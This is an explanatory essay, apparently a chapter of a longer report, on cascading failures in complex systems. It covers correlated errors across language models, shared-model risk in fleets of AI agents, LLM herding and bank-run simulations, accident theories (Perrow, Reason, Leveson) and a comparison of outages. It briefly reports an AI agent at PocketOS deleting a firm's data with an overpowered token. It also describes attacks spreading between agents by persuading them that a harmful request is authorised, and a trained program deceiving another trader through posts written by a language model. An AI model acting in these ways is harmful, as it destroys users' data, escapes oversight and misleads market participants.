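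That is evidence only for the surprising behaviour. The rest of the scenario is Hochstein's prediction. A company could prepare for such a scenario by making agents log every change and giving staff a single switch to stop them all. Amazon's engineers did something similar in October 2025 when they turned off the automatic failover, but only after working out that it was doing harm.

### Different models, same mistakes

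If many companies' agents run on one model, a flaw in it can affect all of them at once. In 2023, Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, predicted that people would look back on a future financial crisis and find that everyone had relied on "either one data aggregator or one model", according to *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024).

Bad data can cause problems even if the models differ. In 2024 the ride-hailing company Lyft published a forecast in which a typing error put the expected rise in a measure of its profitability at 5 percentage points instead of half a point. Frazier writes that trading programs quickly bought the shares, which rose 60 per cent in after-hours trading before people noticed the mistake.

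The economist Tyler Cowen thinks more AI will reduce the danger. He expects the number of models to grow and trading strategies to become more varied, because firms with original models should do better for their clients. This variety helps only if different models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. On average they did so 60 per cent of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

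Some of this agreement may come from the test questions rather than the models. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a question on which all 37 models it tested chose the same supposedly wrong answer, and six more on which 36 did. It concluded that models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed. Flawed questions probably make up a larger share of the "errors" of very accurate models, so they could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

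Newer results are consistent with Kim and colleagues'. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75 per cent of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 98 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models tested was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

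Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since sensible employers would also reject many of the same unsuitable applicants. Still, a company that uses a second model to check the first should not assume they will fail independently, for the same reason that a server and its backup should not run the same security program.

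### A risk that more agents cannot dilute

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyze how sharing an AI model affects a group of agents as the group grows. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper presents their own views. In their analysis, each agent's losses come partly from its own mistakes, which are independent of other agents' mistakes, and partly from an event that hits every agent at once, such as the discovery of a malicious instruction that works on the shared model.

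As a company adds agents, losses from their separate mistakes average out, but losses from the shared event do not. Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 per cent of months. If an agent's own mistakes cause an average loss of 1 a month, and the shared event causes a loss of 100 per agent in one month out of 100, the average loss per agent is 2 a month. In the worst 5 per cent of months it is about 21, because one in five of those months contains the shared event. It stays at about 21 whether there are a thousand agents or a million. Without the shared event, it would fall towards 1 as the number of agents grew.

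The general formula for a very large group is Mp/(1 − τ) + μ, which does not depend on the number of agents. M is the loss per agent from the shared event, p is the probability of that event, and μ is the average loss from an agent's own mistakes. The fraction of worst cases is 1 − τ, which must be at least as large as p.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, since a larger group cannot average away an event that hits everyone. Its practical importance depends on how large M and p are, which Nagaraj and Lee don't claim to know. They describe all their numbers as illustrative. A fleet-wide failure may have happened once or never, so there is almost no data for estimating p.

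They also argue that only preventing the action, not monitoring it, can reduce irreversible harm. This again assumes that no review can catch the action in time. The deletion at PocketOS seems to fit that assumption, since nobody could have intervened within nine seconds. But a recent backup on another volume would have made the deletion reversible, so whether an action is irreversible depends partly on how people have built the system.

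### Chain reactions between agents

Agents can also set off failures in one another. Nagaraj and Lee represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. For each pair of agents, the model specifies the average number of events at the second agent directly caused by one event at the first. These averages form the branching matrix, and its spectral radius is the factor by which the number of events is multiplied from one generation to the next in the long run. Cascades die out if this factor is below 1. Otherwise the rate of events keeps growing.

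If each event at agent A causes two events at agent B on average, and each event at B causes 0.3 at A, one event at A leads to 0.6 events at A after a round trip. The cascade dies out, although A looks dangerous by itself (the spectral radius is √0.6, or about 0.77). If each event at B caused 0.6 events at A, the round trip would produce 1.2 and the cascade would grow. The two booksellers' prices rose because each round of repricing also multiplied them by more than 1.

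If every agent affects every other equally, the spectral radius is k, as in the earlier models of cascades. Splitting the agents into m equal groups with no contact between them divides k by m. A group with k = 1.5 would be unstable, but splitting it in half lowers k to 0.75, so each spontaneous event leads to an average of four events, including itself. This assumes that agents don't interact more within their own half after losing contact with the other.

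Separating the agents' computers may not be enough to contain an attack, because agents can also talk to each other. An agent that an attacker controls might spread the attack through shared passwords and tools, or by persuading another agent that a harmful request is authorised. If each affected agent passes the attack to an average of 0.8 others by the technical route and 0.4 by persuasion, the attack would die out by either route alone, but the total of 1.2 means it can keep spreading. Adding the two numbers is valid only if a persuaded agent can then spread the attack by both routes, which Nagaraj and Lee assume but do not show.

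Giving every agent a different model would not remove all shared risk either. In another version of Nagaraj and Lee's mathematical model, each agent loses 1 through its own mistakes, plus a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss because it imitates them. The average loss settles at 1/(1 − λ), which is 1.25 when λ is 0.2 and 5 when λ is 0.8. If agents imitate each other more when markets are in trouble, their losses rise together even though they have no AI model in common. Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture, because no experiment has tested whether agents imitate each other more under stress.

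Programs can also act in unison without imitating each other. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, Chiodo and Müller (2025) imagine several electricity companies that each control their customers' car chargers and appliances. Each company works out that demand is lowest at 2 a.m., so they all switch the devices on then. Chiodo and Müller also point out that halving the number of systems cuts the number of possible interactions to about a quarter. For example, going from twenty systems to ten reduces the number of pairs from 190 to 45. This is a reason to have fewer systems, but it conflicts with Gensler's warning if having fewer means depending more on each one.

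### Do agents follow the crowd?

Experiments can at least test whether agents imitate each other in calm conditions. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a well-known herding experiment, replacing the human traders with language models. (Lee also co-wrote the mathematical model above.) Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value, saw what earlier traders had done, and then bought, sold or did nothing. A trader who follows the crowd ignores the hint. In an information cascade, traders do the same thing regardless of their hints, so later traders learn nothing new from their trades.

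The models followed their own hints 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the financial professionals in the original experiment. Cascades appeared in 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions and roughly 20 per cent of people's. However, the models' behaviour depended on their instructions. When told to maximise profit, they sometimes followed the crowd when this was profitable, but they also did so more often when it was not.

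In another variation, Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad. In about a quarter of all decisions, the models then mistakenly bought on bad news or sold on good, although the instructions stated the probabilities in full. The models had probably learned the usual meaning of the colours from human writing. Most language models are trained on similar text, so many agents could share a quirk like this.

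The low rate of herding does not rule out AI agents trading in the same direction in a real market. The experiment gave each trader a separate hint, but traders in a real market read many of the same announcements. If their agents all trust their own reading of an announcement, and the models read it the same way, they will trade in the same direction without following anyone. The study also used models that newer ones have since replaced. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites an experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings when these were included in their input.

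### Simulated bank runs

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies a situation in which acting alike is dangerous even when each decision is sensible. Fifteen agents hold deposits at one bank and decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. The bank pays them from its cash first, and when that runs out, it has to sell assets at a discount.

A hypothetical example shows why a few withdrawals can ruin such a bank. The bank owes 15 depositors $1 each and has $3 in cash and $13 in loans. It can sell the loans early only at half price. The first three withdrawals use up the cash, and each one after that forces the bank to sell $2 of loans. After five withdrawals it owes $10 and has $9 in loans, so it can no longer pay everybody, although it started with more than it owed. A depositor who expects others to withdraw is therefore better off withdrawing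 before them.

Fu and colleagues tested seven models five times each. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs (77 per cent). In a second setting, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower, and 83 per cent of the runs failed. In a third, 15 investors had to pledge enough money to start a project, and only 23 per cent of the runs failed. Hesitating did less harm there because investors got their pledges back if the project did not start.

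The researchers chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or collapse, so the figure of 77 per cent does not estimate how often real banks would fail. Each agent also stated a probability of withdrawing, which the simulation used to decide at random whether it withdrew. An agent that states a probability of only 5 per cent in every round has a 46 per cent chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds, so even small probabilities can lead to a bank run. All the agents in a simulation used the same model, so the experiment cannot show whether a mix of models would do better.

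Comparing different rules is more informative because it keeps those conditions the same. When depositors could form coalitions whose members promised not to withdraw, the failure rate fell from 77 to 26 per cent. These promises worked best when many agents made them early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. Agents made fewer early commitments when they were paid to commit than they did under unpaid agreements. But the simulation enforced every promise, which a real bank might find difficult in a panic.

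### From simulated markets to live ones

Simulated stock markets give conflicting results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders mostly kept prices near the asset's underlying value, unlike people in similar experiments. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), also using only AI traders, found that they showed many of the habits documented in human investors. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread and produced bubbles. It also cites evidence that the choice of model changes how a simulated market behaves and that similar instructions make agents act alike. The results may therefore differ largely because researchers set up their markets differently.

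Agents can also learn to exploit each other. In one experiment in the survey, a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The program learned to mislead another trader that relied on the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50 per cent. It did this much as Sarao misled other traders with false orders, except that it found its method through trial and error instead of having a person design it.

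None of these simulations contains everything that may have mattered on 6 May 2010, such as the late price reports and the five-second pause. A simulation includes such things only if its designers think of them, and the failures in Ohio and at Amazon depended on connections that the designers of those systems had missed. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) develops scenarios for AI-run electricity grids and welfare services, and describes research on such risks as only beginning.

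*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) studies agents trading in live markets. It uses agents from four model families and records what each agent saw before it acted. The agents differed in whose messages they could see, which makes it possible to look for the effect of communication. Stock phrases developed on the agents' message boards, but agents can share phrases without making the same trades. Unless the agents trade enough to move prices, even a live experiment leaves out the feedback in which one program's sales cause another to sell.

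Economists can measure herding in real trading by comparing the share of buyers in a group with the share expected if everyone decided independently. The survey found no study that did this for live trading by AI agents. To do it, researchers would need to know which orders came from agents and which models those agents used. Frazier suggests requiring financial institutions to disclose which models they rely on, and the International Monetary Fund has called for regulators to demand information about AI from financial firms other than banks.

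## Theories of why complex systems fail

The best-known theories of why complex systems fail come from people who studied nuclear plants, warships and hospitals, mostly before software ran stock markets and cloud services. Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents from a single event, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

### Three Mile Island

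In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. It passes the heat to a second loop of water, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for students, lists four failures in the first 13 seconds:

1. Pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked through some seals and caused a false signal.
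2. Emergency pumps started, but no water flowed, because maintenance staff had closed the valves two days earlier and not reopened them.
3. Pressure rose around the core, and a relief valve opened to let some of it out. The valve then stuck open.
4. A light in the control room indicated that this valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but the core kept giving off heat, and for more than two hours its cooling water escaped through the open valve. No instrument measured how much water the core had left. The operators could see the water level in a connected tank, the pressuriser, and it was rising because steam was forming in the core. They had been trained not to let this tank fill up, because pressure shocks could then burst the pipes. So they cut back the pumps forcing fresh water into the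 core, and more than half of the core melted.

Perrow points out in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* that three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced a situation that nobody at the plant understood. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he repeats a remark, presumably a joke, that officials should perhaps arrange for a pipe to break, because they had a procedure for that. Perrow called an accident "normal" if it follows from a system's design, however rarely it happens.

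### Four kinds of system

Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. A system is likely to be complex in his sense if its parts sit close together, one part serves several others, and operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. Suppose a chemical plant saves fuel by using waste heat from one process to warm another. A broken heat exchanger then disrupts both processes, and the operators see two sets of symptoms mixed together. Perrow called the opposite kind of system linear, because a failure in it affects later steps in an expected order.

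| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

When a dam bursts, nobody can stop the water, but it is easy to understand what happened. A university is hard to understand but has plenty of slack, so a dean can find a substitute for a missing teacher or put off a decision. Perrow expected normal accidents in the systems at the top right of the table, which are hard to understand and have little slack.

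Perrow doubted that better management could prevent these accidents, because systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need two incompatible kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central control, since someone with a view of the whole system has to respond at once, but complexity requires giving power to the operators on the spot, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. He wanted to redesign the most dangerous systems or give them up, and he thought the case for closing all American nuclear plants was clear.

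He placed each system in the table by his own judgement. He put power grids on the linear side, and when a line fails, its load does move to neighbouring lines as engineers expect. But the Spanish blackout of 2025 would fit better on the complex side, because it had unforeseen side effects.

### How safety devices can cause accidents

The emergency pumps, the relief valve and the indicator light at Three Mile Island were all there for safety. The plant had added the light after the same valve failed once before. Until then, operators could not easily tell whether the valve was open, and the light led them to believe wrongly that they could.

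The Fermi reactor near Detroit is another of Perrow's examples. A safety committee had insisted on adding pieces of sheet metal, which did not appear on the blueprints. One of them came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. The updated edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* also mentions Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped cause the 1986 disaster. Perrow argues that every added safety device brings new parts, which can fail or interact with the old ones in unexpected ways. Staff who trust the device may also take less care.

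A safety device that improves a dangerous plant can make a very safe one worse. Suppose a plant would have a serious accident once in 1,000 years on average, and a new device would prevent nine out of ten of these. The device makes the plant safer if it causes serious accidents less often than once in about 1,100 years. If the plant would have had an accident only once in 100,000 years, the device must cause them less often than once in about 111,000 years. Perrow's examples prove that safety devices can cause accidents, but nobody can tell from them how often this harm outweighs the benefit.

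### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study organisations that had run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers and with air traffic controllers to study them.

An aircraft carrier launches and lands planes on a short, crowded deck, with a young crew that keeps changing. Orders normally come down through the ranks, but anyone on deck who sees a danger can stop flight operations immediately, and when things get difficult, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. Carriers switch between the two as conditions change.

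Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, list five habits that later researchers drew from studies of high-reliability organisations. Members of these organisations look for and report small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to expertise over rank. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, stress that these habits take effort from people at every level.

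The researchers chose their cases because they had good safety records. This makes it hard to know whether the habits caused the records, since organisations with the same habits and worse luck were not in the sample. Most of the cases were also public bodies without competitors, so they were not under pressure to cut costs to survive. Air traffic control is a poor counterexample to Perrow because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. In *Issues in safety science*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins makes the more basic objection that nobody can identify real high-reliability organisations on which to test the theory.

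### Sagan's nuclear near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of American nuclear weapons as his test. That record looked like a success for high-reliability theory. The armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan searched the records for near misses and found many.

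In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. He set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

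A safeguard led to another near miss. The Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar's signal was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber crashed near the base with four nuclear bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost both sources of information at once, much as they would in a real attack.

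Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan also added to Perrow's theory by showing how self-interest interfered with learning. Units and commands protected themselves, so training was often ineffective and the lessons they drew from accidents were sometimes harmful.

The near misses are less conclusive than Perrow suggests. Someone or something stopped each of them from becoming a disaster, as a high-reliability theorist would expect. But the lack of a disaster is weak evidence of safety. Even if the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 45 years would have been 64 per cent.

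### Layers of defence and the drift towards danger

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind the other. Each slice has holes, but a problem causes an accident only if it passes through a hole in every slice. Some holes come from mistakes by the people at the controls, which take effect at once. Others are latent faults, which designers and managers may have left years earlier. Reason thought that removing latent faults would improve safety more than trying to prevent operators' mistakes.

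If three checks each independently miss one fault in ten, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave a reason to doubt that the checks would be independent. In a 1997 paper, he described work as having three boundaries: the cost at which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload at which staff cannot cope, and the point at which the work becomes unsafe. Managers save money to stay away from the first boundary, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Both move the work towards the third.

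People can see financial losses and feel exhaustion, but they often cannot see the safety boundary until they have crossed it. A utility that trims trees every four years instead of three saves money and probably notices no harm, so the next year somebody proposes trimming every five. The other defences make this drift harder to notice because they absorb the small failures that would have warned people.

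The same pressure can also weaken several defences at once. Suppose that on one day in 100 everybody is so rushed that each of the three checks misses half the faults. On those days, one fault in eight gets through. This raises the yearly average to about one in 450, twice the previous rate, and more than half of the faults that get through do so on the rushed 1 per cent of days.

### Faults that are always there

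Reason's model suggests that an organisation might one day close most of the holes in its defences. But Cook thinks complex systems always run with some parts broken, and keep working because they contain spares and staff work around the faults. Perrow's evidence from Three Mile Island fits this well. The plant had one or two thousand valves, and staff testified that they expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times, for no good reason.

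If faults are always present, an investigator who finds some after an accident has not necessarily explained it. Perrow notes that nobody inspects the plants that had the same faults but no accident. If half of all plants have a certain pair of faults, an investigator has a 50% chance of finding the pair at the accident plant even if it had nothing to do with the accident. Investigators also know the outcome, so they tend to think that the operators should have foreseen it. Cook considers this hindsight bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents.

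Cook objects to the search for a single "root cause" partly because people who name one then add a rule or a device to block it, which makes the system more complex. He thinks this effort is largely wasted, since the mixture of faults keeps changing and the same accident was already very unlikely to happen again.

That last claim is too strong. The type of relief valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had already failed at least 11 times at other plants. In September 1977 one stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as those at Three Mile Island later did. Davis-Besse was running at only about 9 per cent of full power, so its operators found the fault before the core was damaged. A repair that blocked this sequence could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

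### What automation leaves to people

In Cook's account, faulty systems keep running largely because skilled people keep them running. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes that job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to turn into rules and leave the operator with the rest, including the emergencies that nobody foresaw.

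The operator also has to watch the automatic system for failures, but people are bad at watching for rare events. An alarm can do the watching, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. In Ohio in 2003, an alarm system failed and nobody in the control room noticed for about an hour and a half. An operator who has to take over may be out of practice, and must first find out what state the system is in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training operators.

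Her argument doesn't imply that automation makes systems less safe overall. Suppose an operator has to take over once a week and gets it wrong 1 per cent of the time, causing about one failure every two years. Better automation reduces the takeovers to one every two years, but the operator is now so out of practice that he gets 20 per cent of them wrong. The system then fails about once every ten years, a fifth as often as before, even though each takeover is 20 times more likely to go wrong.

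### Accidents in which nothing breaks

All these theories start from the failure of something, whether a valve, a check or a person. The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks this misses a growing share of accidents, which happen "even though nothing failed" (quoted in the trade magazine *Control*). In *Safety III* (2020), she classes Reason's Swiss cheese model among those that treat an accident as a chain of failures.

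Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, uses a model of the system to choose commands and feedback to keep the model up to date. An accident can happen when the model is wrong, when a necessary command comes too late, or when two controllers send conflicting commands. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the lander's legs jolted as they unfolded, and the software misinterpreted the signal from the leg sensors as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and software both worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have saved the lander.

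Leveson's approach also leads to a specific remedy for Three Mile Island. The light showed operators only the command sent to the valve, so they could not tell from it whether the valve had closed. A sensor on the valve would have shown them that it was still open. Because such remedies exist, Dulac, Marais and Leveson consider Perrow unnecessarily pessimistic.

Analysts can easily describe almost any past accident as a loss of control, or find the gaps in defences that the Swiss cheese model describes. A better test of Leveson's method is therefore whether engineers who use it on a new design find dangers that other methods miss.

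### Could anything prove Perrow wrong?

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents and that its terms are too poorly defined to tell which ones. Perrow's own figures support the first point. According to Ohio University, he estimated that about 10 per cent of the roughly 3,000 events that American nuclear plants reported each year were accidents, and that 5 to 10 per cent of those were system accidents, his other name for normal accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, or at most 1 per cent of reported events.

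Most of the famous disasters fall outside the theory too. Perrow argued that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. He also rejected the label for the 2008 financial crisis, although several other scholars had applied it.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that management failures explain even Perrow's main example, and that it was not a normal accident. Perrow's article contains good evidence for this view. After the incident at Davis-Besse, engineers at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo warning that operators should not cut back the water too early. The memo went from office to office for months, and the company sent it to the plants only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

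Perrow had already argued that a warning like this stands out only afterwards. The regulator was receiving about 2,000 reports a year, and some of the company's own experts thought the engineers' advice was dangerous. The new instructions did prove dangerous when another plant followed them a few months later, and the company changed them back to something closer to the old ones. This is good evidence that the right instruction wasn't obvious. But the company could at least have told other plants that the valve might stick open while the water level was misleading. Hopkins seems right that better management could have prevented this accident, though it doesn't follow that managers could foresee every such combination.

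Hopkins objects that the terms are vague. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, go further and conclude that the theory does not appear to be refutable. However long a system has run without a normal accident, one might still happen tomorrow. Whether a failure counts as a normal accident also depends on where an analyst draws the system's boundary. A single computer that crashed in July 2024 had an ordinary component failure, but an airline whose crews, aircraft and scheduling program then delayed each other looks much more like a normal accident. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory, because designers continue to behave as though it were false.

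Perrow wrote in 1981 that the United States should expect about 16 more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents within five years, but nobody can check this without knowing what counts as a near accident. In a 2001 encyclopedia entry, he wrote that the growth in air traffic guaranteed a catastrophic accident every month. In 2017, no large commercial passenger jet anywhere in the world had a fatal accident. Perrow had expected most of the crashes to be preventable, so the lack of crashes doesn't refute his theory, but he underestimated how many of them people would prevent.

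Perrow also admitted that he was surprised by what happened on 1 January 2000. Many computers stored years as two digits, and some people feared a worldwide breakdown on that date. There were many failures, but they stayed separate. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that his theory suited single systems, such as a nuclear plant, better than the looser connections between systems.

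### Measuring complexity

A weaker version of the theory can be tested. If Perrow is right, complex and tightly coupled plants should have more accidents than other plants, even if nobody can predict when. Frederick Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, counted accidental releases of hazardous substances at 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. He treated a refinery's available resources as a factor in its coupling, since an organisation with little to spare has little slack. Resources and releases were related at a significance level of 0.01, meaning that if there were no real relationship, one at least that strong would appear by chance in about 1 in 100 such studies.

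Wolf concluded that tight coupling may result from managers' budgets as well as from the chemistry of refining. This usefully corrects Perrow, who mostly treated coupling as part of the technology. But a refinery short of money may also put off replacing worn pipes, which will cause more leaks without any unexpected interaction. Most releases are probably ordinary component failures, which Perrow's theory was never meant to explain. The title of Wolf's paper therefore overstates what the paper shows.

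*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) tested 15 measures of complexity in a study with 32 people. Five correlated with how people experienced the systems, which they found less predictable as complexity rose. That is encouraging, because a test with the usual 5 per cent threshold would pick out only about one of 15 irrelevant measures by chance. The study addresses an important part of Perrow's argument, whether people can predict what a computer will do, but it doesn't show that less predictable systems have more accidents.

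### Careful firms in a fragile market

Perrow's 1984 book did not cover financial markets. Between 2017 and 2020, Min, Borch and colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions, most of them firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. Min and Borch argue that automated markets have both of the properties that Perrow said make accidents normal. Programs watch the same lists of offers and can react within millionths of a second, and nobody can foresee how so many strategies will combine. As a sign that such accidents are normal, Min and Borch cite an average of about 14 small flash crashes per trading day. That evidence is weaker if, as Henrichs and colleagues believe, many of these crashes are each caused by a single large order.

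They also asked whether the habits of high-reliability organisations could help. Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades with machine-learning models, let them interview its staff, attend meetings and read its incident reports. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor had cut both undersea cables connecting the firm to America, which the network company had laid far apart to prevent this. Tyler's program ran on a server beside the exchange's computers near Chicago and could keep trading, but the staff in London could no longer monitor it at full speed.

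They still had a slower tool from the exchange, but the head of trading decided this was not good enough and used the firm's "kill switch" to withdraw from the market. Other firms routinely do this when they are losing too much money, but Tyler did it because it could no longer see what the program was doing. In 2018 Tyler also hired a law firm to run an imaginary disaster, followed by a mock investigation. The engineers had to loosen some of the firm's controls before the program could go wrong badly enough for the exercise.

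Tyler agreed to let the researchers name it, so it probably expected to look good. Min and Borch checked staff accounts against internal documents, and they admit that the firm has gone further than most. Even so, Tyler took almost 30 minutes to stop trading. Min and Borch think it would have responded much faster to a critical fault. It would have needed to, because a runaway program losing money at Knight Capital's average rate would lose about 300 million dollars in half an hour.

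Their most important argument is about what happens when many firms are careful at once. They base it on the record of the Flash Crash and the work of the sociologist Donald MacKenzie rather than on the interviews. Trading firms buy fast price data directly from each exchange and check it against a slower public feed that combines all the exchanges. On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's direct data was late by about 0.008 seconds on average, but its public data for some shares was late by more than 20 seconds. Because the two no longer matched, many programs paused trading. The regulators' staff did not think these pauses played a dominant part in the crash, while Aldrich and colleagues give late data more weight.

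Withdrawing was sensible for each firm, but the effect depends on how many others have already left. Suppose ten firms each offer to buy 100 contracts at every price step. A sale of 2,000 contracts then lowers the price by two steps. If one firm leaves, the same sale lowers it by 2.2 steps, which hardly anyone would notice. If five leave, it lowers the price by four steps, and if nine leave, by 20. A firm that assumes the others will stay will therefore see almost no harm in leaving.

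Min and Borch suggest requiring market makers to stay in the market when prices are falling. In 2021 the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME's Amsterdam exchange excused them altogether when prices were extremely volatile. A stricter duty would conflict with the kill switch, because a firm in Tyler's position would have to keep trading with a program it could not properly monitor. Min and Borch accept that such firms must be free to leave, so the rule would need exceptions, and regulators would have to decide in advance which reasons for leaving are acceptable.

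## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Min and Borch worry that a sensible precaution does harm once enough firms take it. Something similar happened outside financial markets, with protective relays in Ohio and with Microsoft's failover. The table compares nine of the cases, starting with the five clear cascades. The two times it gives are measured from the trigger, which for Ohio is the loss of the first main line.

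| Case | Trigger | Latent fault | Way of spreading | Time to worst point | What stopped it | Time to recover | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Lines touched trees | Overgrown trees, dead alarms | Load moved to other lines | 67 minutes | Healthy areas separated | Up to 4 days | 50 million people without power |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Very large sell order | Selling tied to volume | Resales, departing buyers | 13 minutes | Five-second pause (disputed) | About 30 minutes | Over 20,000 cancelled trades |
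| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Generators tripped | Poor voltage control | Each trip raised the voltage | 32 seconds | Lines to neighbours opened | 12 to 16 hours | Two countries without power |
| Amazon, 2025 | One slow program | Race condition | Retries, failed tests, failover | Hours for some services | Manual repair, limits on requests | 14.5 hours | Thousands of companies disrupted |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Heavy traffic, missing servers | Defect from July | Failover to identical servers | 2 hours | New update | 24 hours | Email down for most of a day |
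| FAA, 2026 | Forced installation | Incompatible equipment | Flood of messages | Not public | Blocking two sites | 5 hours for take-offs | Up to 12,462 cancelled flights |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty data file | Missing input | None between computers | 78 minutes | Withdrawing the file | 10 days | 8.5 million computers crashed |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One server missed in an update | Old code that could not stop | None | 45 minutes | Knight stopped the orders | 5 days to a rescue | Over $460 million |
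| PocketOS, 2026 | AI agent's delete command | Powerful token, backups beside data | None | 9 seconds | Nothing left to delete | 30 hours | One firm's data, its customers' work |

The 32-second figure relies on Digital Substation's time for the complete blackout in Spain and Portugal, 12:33:29. The number of companies that Amazon's outage disrupted comes from *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a report by the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre owners.

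### Three kinds of failure

A failure is a cascade if the damage keeps growing after the first faulty part stops, which is the test applied to Knight. By that test, PocketOS, like Knight, had a fast failure inside one firm, and CrowdStrike's customers had a simultaneous failure. Speed and harm don't show whether a failure is a cascade. The fastest failure in the table was a single deletion, the cascade in Ohio took more than an hour, and the CrowdStrike file did more damage than most cascades. The FAA's case will stay doubtful until someone explains how the second site became involved.

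Some failures change from one kind to another. At both Delta and Microsoft, a shared defect led to a cascade.

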